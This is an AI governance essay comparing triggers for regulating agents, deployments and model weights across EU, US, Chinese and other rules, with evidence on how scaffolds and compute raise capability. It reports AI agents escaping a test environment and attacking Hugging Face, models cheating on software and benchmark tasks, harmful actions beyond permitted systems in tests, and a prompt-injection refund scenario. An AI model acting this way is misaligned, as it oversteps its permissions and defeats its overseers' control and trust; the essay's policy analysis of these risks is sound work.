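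Technical standards could close some of these gaps. Gardhouse and Oueslati want standards on how to oversee agents to be in place before the high-risk duties begin. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

### The many-hands problem

Suppose a shop's refund agent uses one company's model, a second company's scaffold and a third company's payment tool. A fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint, and the agent pays out money it shouldn't. The model's developer could have trained it to resist such instructions. The scaffold's developer could have required approval for large refunds, the toolmaker could have capped them, and the shop could have checked its accounts sooner. Each might reasonably have expected one of the others to deal with the risk.

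Gardhouse and colleagues describe a many-hands problem, in which control, knowledge and responsibility are so scattered that nobody sees the whole risk. The AI Act addresses this by giving different duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet describes how risk identification might narrow along this chain. The model provider would identify broad routes to harm, the system provider would work out specific scenarios, and the deployer might do little more than fill in a form.

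That division works only if the parties share information, because a model provider cannot foresee every scaffold and a deployer cannot see inside the model. Toolmakers are a harder case because the Act treats them as neither model providers nor system providers. Their obligations come mainly from contracts with the company that builds a high-risk system. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, may write template terms for these contracts, but their use is voluntary. In the refund example, the toolmaker would have no direct duty to cap the payment, even though it is the firm best placed to do so.

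In June 2026, the EU strengthened the original provider's duty to help businesses that adapt its system. If a business changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the business becomes its provider, and the original provider must now supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use, so sellers of general agents will have an obvious reason to specify this.

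### Registering agents

When an agent causes a loss, the victim first needs to know whom to sue. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers an agent that hires people, signs supply contracts and sets prices over several days. A supplier who has dealt only with the agent may have no way to find the user who instructed it, even if that user is responsible.

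Registration solved the same problem for companies. A company must give the state an address and the name of someone who will accept legal papers, so claimants do not have to track down its shareholders. Hadfield proposes that the law require agents to have a public, durable identity that can be traced to an accountable person or business. Private registries could help their members but could not settle claims by outsiders.

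Hadfield's proposal could also require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. A regulator could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, which would quickly destroy the agent's commercial value. Hadfield calls this a form of off-switch. A practical advantage is that many businesses would share the work of enforcement.

Hadfield also recommends a confidential registry of frontier models, through which the government would learn about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks. The agent registry would be public because courts and claimants have to use it. A state could sensibly have both, since they serve different purposes.

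The most detailed registration plan is the United States' AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes it as pending before the Senate commerce committee. The bill would let consumers send agents to shop and manage accounts on large online platforms. The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* defines these as platforms with more than 50 million American customers in a month. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's special interface.

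The draft would also tie agents' duties to the authority they are given. An agent could hand a task to another company's agent only with the user's specific, revocable permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties as the first. This partly addresses the many-hands problem, because the duties would still apply when a task is outsourced. A pattern of violations by an agent would count against its provider, which could lose its registration.

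But while registration lets a victim find out whom to contact, it doesn't determine who should pay. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses when an agent exceeds its instructions.

### Limits, records and ways to stop

The most direct agent-level duty is to limit the agent's permissions. Nannini and colleagues emphasise that these limits should be enforced outside the model. For example, a payment program can reject refunds above €100 whatever the model outputs, whereas the model may misread a system prompt that forbids them, or an attacker may override it.

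Agents also need to keep logs, so that an investigator can reconstruct a long chain of actions. The US draft would require agents to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, which protects privacy but would also let a dishonest user erase evidence. A safety law would need to have someone other than the user keep a copy, at least for agents with dangerous permissions.

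An agent also has to prove its identity. Estonia's government has drafted a plan for an "agent code", which would link an agent to a person in a shared register. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports objections from Cybernetica, a company that helped design the country's digital government. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure and that it would also need authentication and signatures about as strong as those of a national identity card. Otherwise, users who gave a poorly secured agent broad authority could make the whole system less safe.

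The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them in a safe state, but stopping an agent is harder than this implies. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an automatic kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. An agent can't unsend an email, and if it stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave the database unusable. Withdrawing the agent's passwords and access keys is often more dependable than sending it a stop command, because outside systems then reject its requests even if the scaffold is faulty.

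Incident reports matter more for agents than for chatbots, because some failures arise between agents that belong to different companies. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one central body collect what companies already report under the AI Act. The US draft would have platforms report suspected breaches of their security standards to the FTC. This is useful because a platform may notice misbehaviour that the agent's provider has missed or would rather not mention.

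### What the rules of 2026 actually regulate

Several governments issued or proposed rules for agents in 2026, but most apply to something other than the agent itself. Singapore's framework covers organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that the organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

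China issued its policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need their authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. It also proposes exploring registration platforms that would hold agents' digital identities and declared capabilities. The strictest measures, such as filing requirements and recalls, depend on the agent's sector.

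Delaware has proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents, PYMNTS reports in *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). Hadfield expects that agents may eventually need to sue and be sued in their own right, and says they would then have to hold assets or insurance to pay claims.

| Measure | Status | Unit that does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, taking effect in stages | Weights for model providers; purpose for system providers |
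| US AI AGENT Act | Bill in committee | An agent's access to a large platform, with registration by its provider |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Deployment |
| China's opinions on agents | National policy document | Deployment, by sector and potential impact |
| Estonia's agent code | Draft that no ministry approved by the deadline | The person for whom the agent acts |
| Delaware's proposal | Proposal | A legal entity |

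The US bill comes closest to an agent-level trigger, but it is a consumer protection measure. The same registration would cover an agent that compares prices and one that manages a bank account, although the FTC could set special terms for sensitive settings. Estonia's code would be an even weaker indicator of how dangerous an agent is. Each person could register one agent in the first stage, and the minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, said the purpose was to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

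### When a changed scaffold becomes a new agent

Scaffolds take little work to write, and developers revise them constantly. The US draft gives the FTC up to 180 days to evaluate a registration, and a developer that updated its agent weekly would release about 25 versions in that time. The draft sensibly registers each provider once for all its agents, but this means that people outside the company may never examine a particular version. A regulator could hardly check them all. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, and agents were only part of their work.

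Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Routine updates can therefore go ahead without a new assessment, but a provider also has a reason to describe its planned changes as broadly as it can.

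Some agents gradually change their behavior without anyone editing them, because they store memories and react to feedback. Engineers call this drift. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This reading is strict but reasonable, because a provider that cannot say how its agent has changed cannot show that the agent still complies.

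A simpler test would compare the actions an agent can take without human approval before and after a change. If the change adds no new actions, the developer could rerun its automated tests and carry on. If it adds one, such as sending money, the law would treat the result as a new agent. The developer could apply this test in minutes, and most updates would pass.

The test has two weaknesses. A new model can make an agent far more capable without adding any permissions, so a change of model should also require a new assessment. For a computer-use agent, A is enormous from the start and may never grow. IMDA also warns that small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems, so the automated tests would have to catch a badly worded prompt.

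### Duties for whoever grants the permissions

A developer who publishes an open-source scaffold may never learn who uses it or what they connect it to, and so could not carry out duties to monitor users or report incidents. The US draft moves much of the burden to the operator by treating a person who runs an agent for their own use as its provider. Someone who downloaded a free agent and connected it to a shopping account through the new interface would then have to register with the FTC. The draft allows self-attestation, which might keep this manageable. It also covers anyone who "offers" an agent, but doesn't say whether publishing free code counts. The developer could reasonably owe a smaller duty to choose safe defaults, such as having the agent ask for approval before any irreversible action.

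Another difficulty is that better models may take over work that scaffolds do now. IMDA already says that developers usually train planning into the model, and a computer-use agent needs few custom connections to other software. If this continues, the scaffold's code will reveal less about what an agent can do.

An agent's authority over somebody's bank account has to come from a person or organisation, not from training, whether the planning happens in the scaffold or in the weights. This is a good reason to put the main duties on whoever grants permissions, such as the employer that gives an agent access to its servers or the bank that accepts its payment orders. Banks and large platforms are also much easier to find than scaffold developers. Such a rule could also cover toolmakers whose tools control access to something valuable.

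It would do less about access that nobody knowingly grants. People click through permission requests without reading them, and an agent that breaks into a computer has no permission that could be withdrawn. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Permissions also belong partly to the deployment, so a law that relies more on them depends less on treating the agent as a separate unit.

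### The four cases

A trigger based on running time or number of copies would cover the developer's internal agents in Case A. One based mainly on action-space could fail badly, because IMDA's scale puts agents confined to a sandbox at the bottom, and that rating is valid only if the sandbox contains them. For agents built on frontier models, a trigger should therefore account for what the model could do if it escaped the sandbox. The US bill would not cover the agents in Case A, since they do not act for consumers on online platforms.

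An agent-level rule adds most in Case B. The start-up controls everything except the weights, so it can carry out every duty described above. The rule applies to it even though its model is small.

The customer-service chatbot in Case C has no tools, so agent-level duties would not apply to it. They would apply as soon as the business let it issue refunds, which would also increase the risk of it acting wrongly.

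The altered open-weight model in Case D is not yet an agent, so the rule does not apply until someone connects it to tools. The operator would then owe the usual duties, but a criminal would probably ignore them. Platforms that checked registration could block an unregistered agent that used the official interface. An agent that controls a person's browser could still pass as that person, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the US bill doesn't address this arrangement.

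## Duties attached to deployments and uses

The person or business that deploys an agent sets its permissions and decides who may use it and for what. Some laws attach duties to those decisions instead of to the model or the agent. A deployer could therefore have no duties for using a model in a recipe app but heavy duties for using the same model in a courtroom.

### Purpose, setting and release

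Proposals to regulate deployment often merge three triggers. A purpose trigger depends on what the AI is for, such as deciding who gets a loan. A setting trigger depends on the conditions in which the AI runs, including its users, its access to data or money, and the safeguards around it. A release trigger applies once outsiders can obtain or use the AI.

A deployment's purpose, access and number of users can vary independently. A bank might use an AI for a sensitive purpose, such as assessing loan applications, on a locked-down computer that only two employees use. An AI company's own coding agent might have an ordinary purpose but access to every server the company owns. A free poetry app has no sensitive purpose or dangerous access, but millions of people may use it.

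| Trigger | Who controls the deciding facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The seller, who describes the product, and the customer, who may use it differently | The EU's high-risk rules |
| Setting | The business that runs the AI | Singapore's voluntary framework for agents |
| Release | The developer or seller | China's rules for public generative AI services |

The setting in which a system is used mostly does not affect whether the EU's high-risk rules cover it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot remove a system from the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. The law already requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

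In July 2026 the EU adopted a ban that combines all three triggers and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may market a system intended to make such material. The ban also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

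### The EU's high-risk route

The European Commission gives the example of a CV-screening tool that a developer sells and a bank uses. Suppose this tool ranks job applicants.

Classification starts with the tool's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the developer's contracts and terms of service also count as evidence of this purpose. The developer classifies its own tool under the supervision of national authorities.

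The purpose then has to match one of two lists. Annex I covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An AI system qualifies if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and health insurance, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include filtering job applications.

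A system on the Annex III list is exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Its provider must document that judgment and register the system. Software that only converted CVs into a standard format might qualify, but the ranking tool would not, because it profiles people, and the Act always treats profiling in these areas as high-risk. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the classification, because the draft guidelines, as quoted by the compliance vendor Enzai, treat linked systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

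Before selling the tool, the developer must set up a process for managing its risks, check the quality of its training data, and build in logging and human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the tool against the Act's requirements, and register the tool in an EU database. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

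The bank's duties are lighter. It has to supervise the tool, follow its instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. It may also have to explain a rejection. But if the bank used a general assistant that was not classed as high-risk to rank applicants, it would become the new provider and take on the developer's duties.

General assistants are the hardest to classify because their sellers often present them as useful for nearly everything. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits it or excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer that the marketing contradicts does not count. This reading could bring many products built on frontier models into the high-risk category, but it is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned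 to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards, the guidance and many of the national authorities were not ready. A type of system already on the market by a cut-off date can stay there without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. That exemption could last for years for industrial equipment, but probably not for an AI product that its developer rebuilds every few months.

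The route has a narrow reach as a frontier safety measure. Annex III mostly covers decisions that can harm individuals, and its areas do not include cyberattacks, pathogen design or automated AI research. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add new uses, but only within the eight existing areas. A ninth area would need new legislation. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however capable they are.

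### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, attach duties mainly to public release. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface. A company or university that develops or uses such a system without offering it to that public is not covered.

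The heaviest duties apply only if a service can also influence public opinion or mobilise people. Its provider must then carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Every provider is responsible for the content its service generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, report it, and correct the problem, including by training the model further.

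Some of these duties concern work done long before release. For example, providers must use lawfully sourced training data, so a developer that hopes to launch a public service must consider the rules during training.

Release is easy to observe because a public service has to attract users, but it is a poor indicator of physical danger. The Chinese rules cover a harmless public chatbot but not a company's private agents, which may have far more access. That scope makes sense for a government concerned about what its citizens read, but much less for one concerned about a model escaping control.

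### The case for regulating use

Supporters of use-based rules often begin with the fact that developers cannot control published weights. The essay *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews Take the Right Approach to Regulating AI* uses a US rule against fake reviews to argue, roughly, that the law should not regulate toolmakers. The rule does not target the companies whose models can write fake reviews. The essay also argues that a developer probably could not train a model to refuse such requests, since an honest customer and a spammer might ask for the same help.

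That example also supports the broader claim that harm depends on context. The text of a review may be identical in both cases, and it becomes fraudulent only when somebody posts it under false pretences. Because context can change after any test, a commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on the rules for drivers and doctors.

Existing law covers many uses of AI. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which protects patients' data from misuse by AI tools even though Congress passed it long before such tools were common.

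Use-based rules can also act on things other than AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends looking at the whole chain of events that leads to harm in a given use, and strengthening whatever limits the harm. For example, a bank that delays large transfers to new recipients protects its customers from scams whichever model the scammer used, if any.

The arguments for regulating only use are persuasive for harms that are limited in size and fairly easy to trace. They are weaker for catastrophes, because punishment deters only people who expect to be caught and have enough to lose. Hardly anyone could pay for a billion dollars of damage, and compensation can't help people who were killed. The spread of weights supports regulating use, but it is also the main argument for acting before release. The case for regulating only use therefore depends on frontier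 models not making catastrophes much easier to cause.

### Objections from frontier risks

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that deception and misalignment are badly suited to regulation at the point of use. Training may give a model a tendency to deceive, which its users generally have little ability to detect. Users may also be the victims of the deception, and it would make little sense to ask a customer to assess the risk that an AI will blackmail them.

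A deployer can limit the damage from an AI's deception without detecting it, by restricting what the AI can access and having someone check its important actions. But the deployer has to know how strict to be, and a small business cannot run the experiments needed to find out. This is a good reason to make developers look for deception and tell deployers what they find. Use-based duties could then require deployers to act on those findings.

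Another objection is that nobody can list all the uses of a general model. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the same tool might serve health care one day and space exploration the next. On this view, regulators who wrote rules for each use would keep falling behind as new uses appeared.

A legislature can list types of consequence, such as losing a job or being refused credit, without naming every product that might cause them. Such a list will still miss whatever legislators failed to imagine, and the EU's is hard to extend. Triggers based on the deployment setting require less foresight. An agent that can move large sums of money needs supervision whether it is buying office furniture or doing something no legislator has thought of.

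Texas HB 1709, which the state's legislature seriously considered until mid-March 2025, best illustrates the dispute over cost. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions materially affecting people's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan say legislators have proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

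The trouble came from the definition of a decision, which included small choices leading to a final one. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to draft the job description might also have required one. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such rules would discourage companies from using AI, or leave senior managers to control every use of it. They cite Jeffrey Ding's research, which finds that general-purpose technologies spread best when many people can experiment with them.

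The total burden depends heavily on how many organisations have to comply. Suppose that 50,000 companies each spent 40 hours a year on assessments, for a total of two million hours. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. To match that total, ten developers would each have to spend 200,000 hours a year, the work of about 100 full-time employees. The figures for companies and hours are invented, but they show how a modest duty on users can take more work overall than a demanding one on developers.

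Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, although they also say that the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The example would apply equally to a larger employer. Much of the problem lies in how this bill was drafted. The EU also lists targeted job advertising as a high-risk use, but it exempts some minor tasks and puts most of the work on the system's provider, who can do it once for all customers.

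Malicious users, such as terrorists, are a more serious problem because they will not comply with duties like impact assessments. Criminal law applies to them but may come too late, so AI rules have to work through the companies whose services they use. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes does this by requiring safeguards from providers, and the EU lists refusal training, output filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. These measures help much less against someone who runs an altered open-weight model on their own computer.

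Leicht adds in *AI Is Not A Product* that rules for individual products miss their combined effects. If smartphones and social media have harmed teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app was responsible, and assessing each one before its launch would not have prevented the harm. Leicht expects AI companions and advisers to raise the same problem. Duties on model weights would not solve it either, because they also apply to one release at a time.

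### Before release

Rules triggered by release, and most rules triggered by purpose, do not cover a model while it remains inside its developer's company. Developers may use a model intensively during this period, and tests can harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a system is put on the market or into service. But a company's first use of a system for its own purposes also counts as putting it into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) therefore concludes that the Act can apply to a system that never leaves the company, and to any general-purpose model built into that system. On this reading, a developer has put a system into service if its agents write code for its products, but not if it only runs them on practice problems.

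The boundary is hard to enforce because an AI company can describe much of its internal work as development. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reads this exemption narrowly, so a model that also did commercial work would probably not qualify.

Writing software and running AI experiments are not Annex III uses, so even if the Act applies to an internal research agent, the high-risk requirements normally would not. Any substantial safety duties would have to come from the rules on the agent's model.

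The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Before testing a high-risk system on the public, a provider needs an approved plan, although approval is automatic if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The test can last six months, with one extension of the same length, and participants must consent. The Act defines such a test as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation also affects the real world, but nobody has planned a real-world test, so these safeguards do not seem to fit.

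California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. It applies from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The harm must be very large, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The law's trigger is training compute, so it does not matter whether the internal work appears on a list of sensitive purposes.

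Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must address internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that legislators weakened this part of the bill before passing it. They removed a requirement to publish the assessments, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

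The state may therefore learn about a danger when the public does not, but only if the developer has assessed it. Neither law requires a developer to get outside approval before it uses a new model for its own research. A setting trigger could fill part of this gap by imposing duties when an internal agent gains access to the internet, the company's model weights or its training code, whether the company calls the work a test or a use.

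### The four cases

The developer's internal agents in Case A fall in the gap before release. China's rules do not cover them, and the EU's testing exclusion probably applies as long as they are confined to tests. California would receive a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. A setting trigger would work better if it accounted for the number of agents and what they could reach if they escaped.

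In Case B, the start-up's duties depend on what its agents do. If they screen job applicants, the EU's high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. Those rules probably will not apply if the same agents search other companies' networks for weaknesses, although that work is more dangerous. A trigger based on the agents' access and supervision would cover both uses.

A purpose trigger works best in Case C. The customer-service chatbot can only answer questions, so in the EU the main requirement is to tell customers they are dealing with an AI. Heavier duties would apply if the business began using it to judge customers' creditworthiness. A release trigger is less selective and would cover the chatbot simply because the public can use it.

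Posting the altered weights in Case D is a release, so a release trigger applies at the right moment, but to a person nobody can identify. EU law may not count the upload as placing a model on the market, because the definition requires a commercial activity. Businesses that later used the model would have whatever duties attach to their purposes. The website hosting the file is much easier to find than the uploader, and requiring it to take down dangerous models would at least slow their spread.

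## How much of the danger comes from weights, scaffolding and setting

Each trigger described so far depends on an assumption about which layer makes an AI dangerous. Researchers can test these assumptions by changing the weights, the scaffold, the setting or the inference compute (the computation spent on running the model) while keeping the rest fixed. Most such experiments measure how well an AI performs tasks, and only a few recent ones measure how often it does something harmful.

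### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser ARC Prize, tested one OpenAI model in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

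| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The weights are the same in every cell. Reasoning effort hardly changed the score with the adapter, but changed it by as much as 45 points in the standard scaffold. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort, so the better scores did not come from spending more. A later version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% with the adapter.

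OpenAI had already complained about the standard scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retained the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and summarised old material. According to The Decoder, the model scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to use a standardised setup for ranking models, but a safety test is meant to find out what a user could get from the model, and here a user needed only to change two settings to get a higher score.

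A good scaffold can also bring a much smaller model into the same range. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model compressed to fit on one graphics card. The agent tested ideas about each game in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. It had a nine-hour limit and no internet access. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, above GPT-6 Astra's best result in the standard scaffold, though the two tests may not have used the same games.

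Some of that score came from the weights, because one of the selected entries switched to further-trained weights after six hours. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single one. Faisal notes that the competition's winning entries are all open source and run offline. A start-up like the one in Case B could therefore download a strong scaffold as easily as it downloads the weights.

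*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas, 2023) gave the first systematic estimates of such gains. It reviewed methods such as prompting, tool use and scaffolding, and converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2×10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26, California's threshold. The estimates came from published results on models that are now obsolete, and each applied only to certain tasks, so they are better evidence that such gains can be large than of how large they are now.

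More elaborate setups don't always help. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models and scaffolds over 21,730 agent runs, with nine models and nine benchmarks. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Some agents looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

### Paying for more computation

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task, to keep tests affordable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested much higher caps by giving private hacking exercises to models released by the end of November 2025. AISI's March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reports that raising the budget from 10 million tokens per attempt to the maximum of 50 million let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's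 tasks. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

AISI found that the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. As a formula,

s(B) ≈ a + b × log₂(B),

where s is the success rate, B is the number of tokens, b is the gain per doubling and a is a constant. Each further gain therefore costs twice as much as the one before. But the starting price is low. An average attempt with the 50-million-token cap cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. An individual criminal could afford many attempts.

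The effect is much weaker for some other kinds of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple scaffold, raised their budgets well above the usual level, and averaged the gains across models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
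| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within a budget of only 16,000 tokens.

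AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen and colleagues found something similar on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points when they told models whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when they didn't. A hacking agent gets plenty of feedback because each attempted intrusion either works or fails. An agent designing a pathogen has no such quick check, so extra computation may help less there, but these studies did not test that.

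### Newer weights or bigger budgets

To compare a bigger budget with a better model, both need to be on one scale. AISI uses the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. At the frontier of hacking ability, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the frontier horizon, at the smaller budget, doubles every 4.7 months as companies release new models. The larger budget is therefore worth about

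log₂(14 / 2) × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

of progress in models. The result doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving one out moves the estimated doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, AISI found, which gives a range of about 11 to 14 months.

This exchange rate applies only to hacking, and only to recent models that can make use of long runs. In The Last Ones, one of AISI's harder tests, models needed both a large token budget and good enough weights to complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also report that the oldest model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving before it reached the 100-million-token cap, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

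Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks tested, and on most of them the gains were concentrated among harder tasks. They succeeded more consistently on five and used fewer tokens on four. New weights therefore mainly extend the range of tasks a model can do at all. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

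ARC-AGI-3 gives a second comparison. In the official scaffold, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score by about 55 points, more than the 37 points the adapter added to GPT-6 Astra's best score. The next update, to GPT-6.2 Astra, raised the score by only 8 points in the standard scaffold, while the adapter added another 30. So a major new generation can matter more than a better scaffold, but between generations the scaffold and the budget account for most of the change. Anyone with access to a model can change its scaffold and budget at any time without asking its developer.

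Larger token budgets also widen the measured gap between model generations. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that tested every model at the smaller budget would underestimate both the latest model's hacking ability and the pace of change.

### From ability to behaviour

Benchmark scores don't measure danger. An AI that is good at puzzle games harms nobody by it, and skill at hacking causes harm only if a person misuses it or the AI breaks into a system unprompted.

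Capability scores can also hide how often a model cheats. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them. METR considers none of these estimates robust. A regulator worried about agents that break rules would find the frequency of cheating more useful than any of them.

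Two companies have since measured harmful behaviour directly. OpenAI tested how often a model compromises the computers around it during hacking exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that running the model with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic instead compared models with different weights on the same test, a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

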